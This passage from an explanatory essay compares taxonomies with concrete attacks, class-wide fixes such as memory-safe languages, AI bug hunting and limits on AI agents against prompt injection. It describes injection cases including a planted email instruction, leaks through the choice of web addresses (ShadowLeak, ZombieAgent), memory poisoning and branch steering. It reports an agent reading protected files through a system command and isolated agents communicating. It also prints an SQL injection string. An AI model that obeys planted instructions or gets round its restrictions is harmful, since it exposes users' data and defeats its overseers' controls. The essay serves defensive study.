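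The taxonomy supplies the idea for such a test, but someone still has to write the Morse code prompt. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* makes a similar point about ATT&CK, whose structured data describes attackers' behaviour but doesn't include procedures that a tester can run. Defenders who replaced concrete attacks with a taxonomy would have categories of attack but no attacks to run as tests.

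Stable categories also make it possible to count how often a problem recurs. For its 2026 list, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents involving language models, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the final ranking was weighted one quarter on incidents and three quarters on a vote by practitioners. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone.

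Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is possible, but the counts can't confirm it. Classification may also contribute to the low count. EchoLeak was a prompt injection that caused a disclosure, so a system that gives each incident one category could count it under either. If many incidents are classified by their result, prompt injection will look rare however well teams defend against it.

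A taxonomy can also reveal categories that a defender has ignored. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) counted the types of record that ATT&CK lists as useful for detecting each technique. It classed techniques with two or fewer types as thinly covered, and averaged the counts for each tactic. If the average were low for reconnaissance, the research attackers do before a break-in, a hospital might realise that it had little chance of noticing an attack at that stage.

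An empty category isn't always worth filling, though. In the products that Virkud and colleagues studied, 53 techniques had no rule at all. The researchers judged that the known detection methods didn't work well for 21 of these, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Other techniques happen outside what the product monitors, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media pages. A vendor that tried to cover every technique would have to add rules that its customers would be better off without.

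### Attacks that fit no category

People build taxonomies from attacks they already know about. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception about ATT&CK is that it describes every attack. ATT&CK includes only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, so new methods are missing at first. Vassilev and colleagues describe their terms as a starting point, not a complete list.

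In addition to its seven families, *Guarding the Guardrails* has a "No Technique" category, because some contest participants got harmful answers by simply asking. It has another for prompts that relied mainly on triggers a program had already optimised, because this category describes how someone found the prompt, not how it works. Without "No Technique", a developer might look for a clever trick where the model had just failed to refuse.

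Categories can also be too narrow. OWASP's 2025 list had an entry for leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. The 2026 version covers any hidden material given to the model, including descriptions of its tools and retrieved documents. A team that used the old entry as a checklist could have protected the instructions and left the rest exposed. Teams can reduce this risk by recording attacks that don't fit any category well and reviewing them together, instead of forcing each one into the nearest category.

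### Longer lists or broader fixes

Virkud and colleagues compared rules and labels but did not run attack variants against the products. The controlled studies of threat modelling relied on counts of threats or on-paper assessments of proposed controls. These results are evidence that taxonomies help people make lists and plans, but they don't show that the resulting fixes block more variants.

The jailbreak experiment by Pu and colleagues comes closer, since models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better after training that rewarded them for spotting disguises that weren't on their list. This suggests using a taxonomy as a set of examples to extend, though people may not learn from a list the way a model does.

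Researchers could test whether taxonomies lead to broader fixes by giving two groups of engineers the same exploit and deadline, and giving only one group the matching taxonomy entry. They would then attack both groups' fixes with held-out variants, some listed in the entry and some not. If the taxonomy helped only against the listed variants, the engineers who had it would have replaced one narrow fix with several.

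## Removing a whole class of software flaw, or finding every instance

Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw by changing a program's design. They can also keep the design and try to find and fix every flaw in the class. Until recently, hardly anyone could search thoroughly enough for that to work, but AI models found so many flaws in 2026 that some developers now think this is possible.

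### How a parameterised query stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`

If someone enters `Ana`, the database returns Ana's orders. If an attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the database receives this command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

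This attack, called SQL injection, works because the quotation mark after `x` ends the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the attacker gets everybody's orders.

A developer who sees this attack might delete quotation marks from text entered in the name box. That blocks the attack, though it also turns O'Brien into OBrien. But another page of the shop may look up orders by number, using `"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id`. An attacker can enter `0 OR 1=1` there. The name filter doesn't run on that page, and it wouldn't help if it did, because the input contains no quotation marks.

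A *parameterised query* keeps the command and the data apart. The program sends `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?` and supplies the name separately. The database treats the name purely as a value, so it looks for a customer who is actually called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The developer doesn't have to guess what attackers will type, and O'Brien keeps the apostrophe. (Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data.)

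A parameter in an SQL query can stand for a value but not for the name of a column or table, so programs that let users choose a column to filter by often go back to building the query by joining text. Anthropic (2026) lists flaws that its models have found in open-source software, including an injection through a column name in DHIS2, a health-data system. The usual remedy is to accept only names from a fixed list.

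Each parameterised query also protects only itself, so one careless line is enough to bring the flaw back, even though programmers have known the remedy for decades. The same list includes a critical injection flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let visitors without an account read from the database. To remove the class from all its software, a company has to stop programmers from writing unsafe queries.

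Google's *safe-by-construction* libraries do this for cross-site scripting, in which a website includes an attacker's text in a page and visitors' browsers run it as code. The libraries define a data type for HTML that is safe to display. Only a few carefully reviewed functions can create this type, and the functions that build pages insert only values of this type as HTML. Reviewers can check those few functions instead of every page. Christoph Kern, a Google security engineer, reported in 2024 that hundreds of the company's web applications built this way had together averaged fewer than one such flaw a year. The figure would be more informative next to the rate for similar applications built without the libraries.

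### Memory safety in Android

C and C++ programs can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or use memory they have already freed, as in the JScript attacks. The newer language Rust prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler rejects code that might use freed memory, and a running program stops if it tries to go past the end of an array. Programmers can switch off some checks in blocks marked "unsafe".

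Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20 per cent in 2025. The count covers both Google's code and code from outside Google. Google's strategy was to write new code in safer languages rather than rewrite all the old code.

A share can also fall because other flaws multiply. If 70 of 100 flaws involve memory one year and 70 of 350 do a few years later, the share drops from 70 to 20 per cent without any improvement in memory safety. The number of flaws per line of code avoids this problem. Vander Stoep puts the historical figure for Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google has found one potential flaw, or 0.2 per million lines.

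That estimate rests on a single flaw, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, but the difference is too large for either problem to matter much. Even if the Rust code turned out to have five times as many flaws, its rate would still be a thousandth of the historical rate for C and C++.

The unsafe blocks don't seem to undermine the result either. They make up about 4 per cent of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If those lines had memory flaws at the same rate as C and C++ code, they would contain around 200. Google found only one, in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have turned any attempt to exploit it into a crash.

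Rust also seems to have saved work. Google's developers spent about 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but teams may still have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it, which could explain some of the difference.

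### What prompted the redesigns

These programmes followed years of individual flaws. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* describes memory-safety bugs as the top contributor to Android's vulnerabilities since its first release. If concrete attacks kept defenders from thinking about classes, one would expect the programmes to have come instead from people working with general categories.

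Firefox offers more direct evidence. In late 2013, a handful of outside researchers sent Mozilla a series of reports about parts of the browser written in JavaScript. Most were "confused deputy" flaws, in which an attacker tricks a more privileged part of a program into acting on the attacker's behalf. Mozilla engineer bholley (2016) recalls in *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* that the mistakes were too subtle for Mozilla to expect every developer to avoid them, let alone people writing add-ons. Even so, it was tempting to give each bug to the developer responsible, along with a scolding.

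Mozilla instead spent a year making the browser safe by default, in a project called Slaughterhouse that took hundreds of patches. It couldn't ban the risky interactions, because existing code depended on them. In 2015 Mozilla discovered that an intruder had got into its private bug tracker and searched for this kind of flaw. When the intruder saw the high-severity bugs, Mozilla had already fixed more than 80 per cent of them in the public version of Firefox. bholley adds that any exploits in the bug reports would probably have been useless to the intruder, since the redesign also covered similar flaws nearby.

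Mozilla later did the same with *prototype pollution*. JavaScript objects inherit behaviour from shared objects called prototypes, so an attacker who alters one can change the behaviour of many other objects. Researchers had used this several times to escape Firefox's sandbox, which is meant to contain an attack on one web page. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company froze the prototypes by default "rather than fixing these problems one-by-one". When an AI model searched Firefox for flaws in 2026, its logs contained many attempts at this kind of escape, which failed because the prototypes were frozen.

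This is close to a test with held-out variants, since the model devised its attacks after the fix. The same model found hundreds of other flaws in Firefox, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain its failure here. These cases show that concrete reports can prompt a redesign, but not how often they do, since Mozilla chose which successes to write about. Both times, several reports of the same kind had arrived before the redesign, which may have made the common weakness easier to see, as comparing two stories did in the analogy experiments.

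Google also uses its record of individual past flaws to decide where to use Rust in Chrome. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), it is replacing code that has had a high density of bugs, such as image decoders and font software.

### Old code, logic errors and faults in the safeguards

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says Firefox's developers can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of code. Chrome is in a similar position. Most of it is still in C++, so Google has added protections to the existing code. One of them, still in deployment, is meant to neutralise up to 90 per cent of use-after-free flaws in the main thread of Chrome's graphics process, with some loss of speed. About 97 per cent of Google's own Chrome code now compiles without warnings about unsafe handling of memory buffers, but Google has only begun extending this work to important graphics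 libraries that Chrome depends on. Google expects diminishing returns from such additions within a few years.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, in which a program runs as written but its author wrote the wrong thing. Anthropic lists a flaw in Rocket.Chat, a messaging system written mainly in a memory-safe language, that let an attacker bypass the login and gain administrator permissions. A compiler can't determine who should be an administrator. Keeping permission checks in one place makes them easier to review, but somebody still has to decide the rules and write them correctly.

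A logic error can even corrupt memory. Browsers' JavaScript engines turn scripts into machine code while the scripts run, and leave out steps that seem unnecessary. One of Mozilla's examples is a mistaken comparison that could make Firefox skip setting up an object's memory before using it. Rewriting the engine in Rust wouldn't prevent this, because Rust's compiler checks the engine, not the machine code it produces.

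The safeguards also have flaws. Firefox runs some outside libraries in a sandbox called RLBox and checks the values that come out, but the AI search found a gap in that check. Anthropic also lists a cross-site scripting flaw in the HTML sanitiser of TYPO3, a website system, which is meant to remove the code used in such attacks. As with the Pixee toolkit, every program that relies on such a component may be exposed until somebody repairs it.

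### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

Finding and fixing flaws one at a time could also eliminate a class if it contains few enough of them. In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Geer (2015), a security researcher, illustrates the difference by saying that fixing one vulnerability is a useful improvement in a program with six but makes no detectable difference in a program with six thousand.

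Ten years before Schneier's question, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for evidence that finding and fixing vulnerabilities was improving software. The data could not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities in a given program at the same rate for years. One would expect a constant rate if the program had too many vulnerabilities for the fixes to reduce their number noticeably.

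Miller (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing list reply, accepted that this might be true where developers treat each bug as an isolated defect. Miller argued that they would do better to look for the same type of mistake elsewhere and fix every copy, often with little extra work. This approach starts from one instance and can cover much of a class without any redesign.

Geer and Schneier disagree less than the words "sparse" and "dense" suggest. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer as believing that vulnerabilities are scarce enough for someone to corner the market in them, and Schneier as calling them plentiful but so unevenly distributed that removing the easy ones still improves security a great deal. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a third view, that intensive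 work can secure a single program such as Chrome, but the world has too much code, changing too fast, for anyone to do this everywhere.

The answer also depends on how quickly defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities. Geer (2019) cites an estimate by the security company Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, or 1,000 in a program of ten million lines. A team that fixes 25 a month would need more than three years to clear them, while programmers kept adding new ones. A team that fixes 400 a month would need two and a half months, which is short enough to make finding every instance worthwhile.

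### AI bug finding in 2026

Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Most of the increase came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, though one such bug is usually not enough to take over the browser.

Mozilla's switch to concrete evidence was an important part of this success. It had earlier asked models to read risky code and point out flaws, but too many of the reports were false. Its newer system has the model build and run a test case for each suspected bug, which eliminates those the model can't reproduce. More abstract reports would have been less useful to Mozilla's engineers, who had hundreds to get through.

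Anthropic had given about 50 partners access to the model in April through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by late May. Chrome's developers built their own system with Google's Gemini and other models. They fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined.

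Mozilla is the most optimistic, concluding that "the defects are finite" and that defenders are becoming able to find them all. It had seen no category of vulnerability that people could find but the model couldn't. It also argues that future models won't discover wholly new kinds of vulnerability, because people design software like Firefox in parts they can understand. If Mozilla is right, an exhaustive search would find even logic errors, which no available redesign would remove.

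Later results don't settle the matter. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) describes what another company's model found after Mozilla's clean-up. The 81 flaws are far fewer than the 271 from the clean-up, but either the first model missed many or developers had added more since, and probably both happened.

The number of security fixes in each Chrome release has fallen too. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 370 for version 151, in July. Google's notes (2026) for version 152, in August, list 327, and its *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for version 153, in September, lists 230. This could mean that fewer flaws are left to find. But Google was moving to more frequent releases, so a later version may contain fewer weeks of work.

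Counts of published vulnerabilities are even harder to compare over time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under one public entry and now publishes an advisory for each. That change alone would raise Firefox's count and make the browser look less secure.

Comparing two searches of the same code gives a better idea of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch has marks. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that Google runs on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. From April to September 2026, an AI system called BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent.

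If the overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities found, the two tools found 66 between them, and about 16 of those were found by both. BigSleep therefore found about 16 of the fuzzer's 37, or 43 per cent. If it also found 43 per cent of all the vulnerabilities in the code, there were about 104, and neither tool found 38 of them. Groß thinks this comparison understates the overlap, and in experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023 it was roughly 60 per cent. With that overlap, the two tools would have missed about three.

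The calculation assumes that a flaw one tool finds is no easier or harder than average for the other to find. Groß concludes that many flaws were within reach of only one tool, so that assumption doesn't hold here. The method also can't count flaws that neither tool can find. The comparison does show that developers added dozens of vulnerabilities to one component in half a year, so even a perfect search would soon have to be repeated. Google now scans new code every day, and in May 2026 this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users.

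### Whether patching has kept up

Finding a flaw helps only if somebody confirms it, fixes it and gets the fix to users. Anthropic's figures for open-source software show a large backlog as of 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
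| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of the suspected flaws. Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the suspected flaws reported to them, and the firms had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before maintainers received them. The 94 per cent confirmation rate is also less impressive than it looks because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

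In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the records in late August for the security company VulnCheck. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger contained 202. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release.

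Between late August and early November, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, while the number of suspected flaws rose by about 11,800. At that pace, maintainers would need around four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws still open. The actual time may be somewhat shorter, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and some of the reports are wrong. But several maintainers told the company they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

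Companies that repair their own code have done better. Anthropic's business customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's clean-up. Security fixes now take 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Volunteers who maintain a library in their spare time don't have engineering staff to reassign to such work.

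Chrome's AI systems also draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities. Developers still have to review them, because AI-written patches often stop the supplied exploit but leave variants of it working. If hurried maintainers accept such patches, the number of fixed flaws will rise faster than the number of closed attack paths.

Published fixes also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3, a freely available model, to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, and $1,000 of computing was enough for an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Repairing hundreds of flaws separately gives attackers hundreds of these opportunities, whereas a design change can remove many flaws before anyone finds or describes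 them.

Google has fixed more than a thousand individual bugs in two versions, but it is still working to remove whole classes of bugs. It expects AI coding tools to speed up redesigns that would once have taken years or never happened. That would weaken the main argument for keeping old C++ code, which is that replacing it takes too much work.

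## Limiting what an AI agent is permitted to do

Developers can redesign ordinary software to remove a whole class of flaw, but nobody knows how to do this for prompt injection, the method behind the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. They can instead limit what an AI agent may read, send or do, so that a successful injection causes less harm.

### An instruction in an email

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails. One is an advertisement from a garden centre, and it ends with a line telling any AI assistant that reads it to reply with its owner's home address. The assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, Priya's request and the emails into one text and gives it to the model. If the model treats the advertisement's last line as an instruction rather than as part of the advertisement, it outputs a command to send the reply. The software sends it because the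 assistant has permission to send email, and Priya sees only a summary.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned developers not to treat prompt injection like SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model processes all of its input the same way, using it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers can put tags around the emails an agent reads, or train the model to ignore instructions inside the tags. Both make injection harder, but the model processes the tags in the same way as the emails, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore the instructions inside them.

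David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fix SQL injection. OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The post also advises against relying on filters for known phrases, which have the same weakness here as pattern filters have against jailbreaks. It recommends safeguards outside the model and passes on the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The garden centre can't send email from Priya's account, so an assistant that has just read the garden centre's email shouldn't be able to either.

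### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's history shows how hard it is to set such a limit correctly. As in EchoLeak, an agent that opens a web address containing private information sends that information to the site's owner. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI has since introduced a series of limits.

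| Limit | What it blocked | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Check on image addresses (December 2023) | Loading images from many unfamiliar addresses | Pages that an agent opened itself |
| No changes to addresses (2025) | Adding private data to an address | Revealing data by choosing among ready-made addresses |
| Automatic opening only of addresses already public (described January 2026) | Quietly opening addresses made for one victim | Small leaks through the choice of public pages |

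The security company Radware found the first gap in June 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how a single email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can search a user's Gmail and the web, send private details to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that the fix let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it received them. This limit was much broader than a filter for the original email would have been, since Radware had many other working versions of that email.

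An agent's choice of web address can reveal private information even if the agent doesn't alter the address. Suppose an agent opens one public page if its user has accepted a job offer and another if not. Neither address contains private data, but the site's owner can tell from the page opened whether the user accepted the offer. Radware reported an attack based on this principle on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

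Radware also got around a limit on ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next. The limit stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connected account such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use the account, so instructions an attacker had planted in the memory could take effect in later chats.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a different rule. An independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may open those addresses automatically. For any other address, it must look for an alternative or show the user a warning. Rehberger calls this a significant improvement, but points out that the owner of a large website already has plenty of public pages for an agent to choose among. The rule also protects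 only those OpenAI products whose developers remember to use it. The 2023 check was at first missing from ChatGPT's iOS and macOS apps.

The 2025 limit looks like a narrow fix caused by a concrete attack, since ShadowLeak altered an address and OpenAI banned altering addresses. But in 2023 Rehberger had publicly described the trick of choosing among addresses, so OpenAI could have tested its fix against that variant.

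Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages had the same gap, although its ban on invented addresses was part of the original release, not a repair. The tool could follow links from pages it had already fetched, and Willison (2026) reports that the researcher Ayush Paul used the choice of links to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. Since Anthropic made this mistake while planning ahead and the other company made it while repairing a reported attack, the cause may simply be that people overlook how much a choice can reveal. However, Anthropic's designers presumably also had the standard attack in mind.

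### Fixing the plan before reading the data

A more general approach is to keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to build agents so that untrusted text has less influence over their actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
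|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Developers must foresee every useful action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any untrusted text | An injection can alter what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified, and some tasks don't divide up this way |
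| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads that text but has no tools | The second model can still produce false or malicious text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that sets out the steps, and ordinary software runs it | An injection can alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It protects only against injections in the request |

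In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Under "plan, then execute", the assistant commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation can't make the assistant email anyone else, but it can change what the boss reads.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines several of these patterns and also tracks where data may go. It would handle the same request as follows.

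1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the calendar. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to the boss.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. To format the entries, it gives them to a second model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the system, calls these labels capabilities. (They have nothing to do with capability thresholds, which concern how able a model is.)
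4. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the action. For example, a policy could refuse to email the schedule to an address that came from an invitation.

The separation in the first two steps guarantees that text in the calendar can't add an action to the program. Protecting the data depends on the policies, which somebody has to write. Neither the separation nor the policies guarantee that the boss receives an accurate schedule.

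### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Task completion fell more in later tests on other tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a main agent divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

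Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program before the agent had read any data. If a search result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent takes that step, while a CaMeL agent can take it only if the planning model included it in the program. Stronger models write programs that cover more of these steps, which may be why they lose less performance.

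Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the guarantee doesn't extend to several agents working together, even if each runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction. The main agent treated the records as untrusted, but included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent trusted the whole request as coming from its user, so it messaged the colleague and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

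They closed this gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps untrusted data out of the instruction channel. This lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with the original CaMeL and never with the two channels, in 949 attempts on each model. The interpreter can still fail to track some data that depends indirectly on untrusted text, so the software may fall short of the theoretical guarantee.

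Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more. Such an agent normally looks again after every click, but a CaMeL planner has to write the whole plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 41 actions and 40 branches, compared with about five actions and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

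Foerster and colleagues gave the protected agent the 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. It solved 28 per cent of them on the first attempt and 57 per cent within five attempts, though the 57 per cent figure is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The protected agent also used nearly twice as many tokens. An alternative design plans one step at a time but hides the results from the planner. In a comparison using a smaller model, it solved a similar share of tasks but used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

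### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler limit in October 2025, which is reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). In one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

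Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, which has all three properties the rule covers: it reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's old messages and sends replies. Its developer could restrict it to messages from approved senders, cut off its access to old messages, or have it draft replies for the user to send. Each option removes a different capability, so no single benchmark score can measure how much the rule limits what agents can do.

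When Radware attacked Deep Research, the agent was reading strangers' emails, had access to a private inbox and could open web addresses. The rule would have required supervision for that combination. An agent without web access couldn't have sent data out through either altered or ready-made addresses, so the rule covers both of Radware's methods even if defenders anticipated neither. Removing web access would also have made the research agent much less useful.

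The word "session" may leave a gap in the rule. An agent could read a stranger's file on Monday, store a note in its memory, and start a new session on Tuesday with access to private email and the web. Tuesday's session appears to have only two of the properties, but the note may contain the stranger's instructions, as in Radware's attack on ChatGPT's memory. A developer applying the rule therefore has to treat stored memory as untrustworthy input if it may contain outside text.

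Conffab's version of the rule includes a diagram that labels every combination of two properties "safe", which is an overstatement. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can change things might still delete files or post abuse, even without access to private data. The rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

### Permissions set too wide

A limit can work as its developer specified and still allow too much. Willison, a software developer who collects such cases, describes an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, which could load images from only certain web domains. One of these was the Google Docs domain, which also hosts Google Forms, a service anyone can use to collect data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own, where an attacker with an Anthropic account could receive stolen files.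 Salesforce's list of allowed domains contained one that had expired, and researchers registered it.

In all three cases, the developer had approved a domain without establishing who could receive data through it. Login credentials cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without defining which actions it is authorised to take there. If a company gives a scheduling agent an employee's full login, the agent may also be able to read that employee's payslips.

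Other limits fail because they block only one route to what they protect. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its file-reading function from opening certain protected files, but its model got the contents by running a system command. Limits also depend on enforcement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

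### Approval requests and harm within the rules

Many of these designs rely on a person to approve risky actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe ones. Even a careful person may be unable to judge a request that involves a command only a programmer would understand, or an email with data hidden in invisible characters. Reviewing an email is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

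OpenAI gives a similar reason for not restricting ChatGPT to a list of well-known websites. Such a list would produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking. If an assistant asked for approval 50 times a day and one request a year was malicious, its user would see about 18,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. Approval is more likely to work if the agent rarely has to ask, so other limits need to handle the ordinary cases.

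Attackers can also do harm through actions that the agent has permission to take. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this *branch steering*. For example, a plan for using a website may include closing the cookie notice. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the model that reads the screen may direct the click to the advertisement, which opens the attacker's site while the agent is still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the click. Some attacks got past each check, and stricter checking also blocked harmless actions.

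CaMeL's policies help less when an agent acts by clicking on a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is displayed. A policy can forbid sending a salary file to an outsider, but a click at a given point might close a window or confirm a payment.

Developers can at least limit the size of such harm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps refunds at, say, £50 per customer, however persuasive the customer is. Willison similarly recommends that any credentials given to a coding agent have strict spending limits and belong to accounts that don't run live systems.

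### Retraining on newly found injections

Developers can also train a model to refuse the injections they know about, and add new ones to the training as people report them. The agent then keeps all its tools. OpenAI says safety training stops most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations, and it uses its check on web addresses against those that get through.

Radware's tests show the weakness of relying on refusals. Deep Research rejected plain requests to send out personal data, but followed an email that presented the same request as routine office work. Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time, while OpenAI measured a 50 per cent success rate for the email it quotes. According to OpenAI, filters for malicious text usually miss such emails too, because recognising them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

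The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo allow a rough comparison with CaMeL.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
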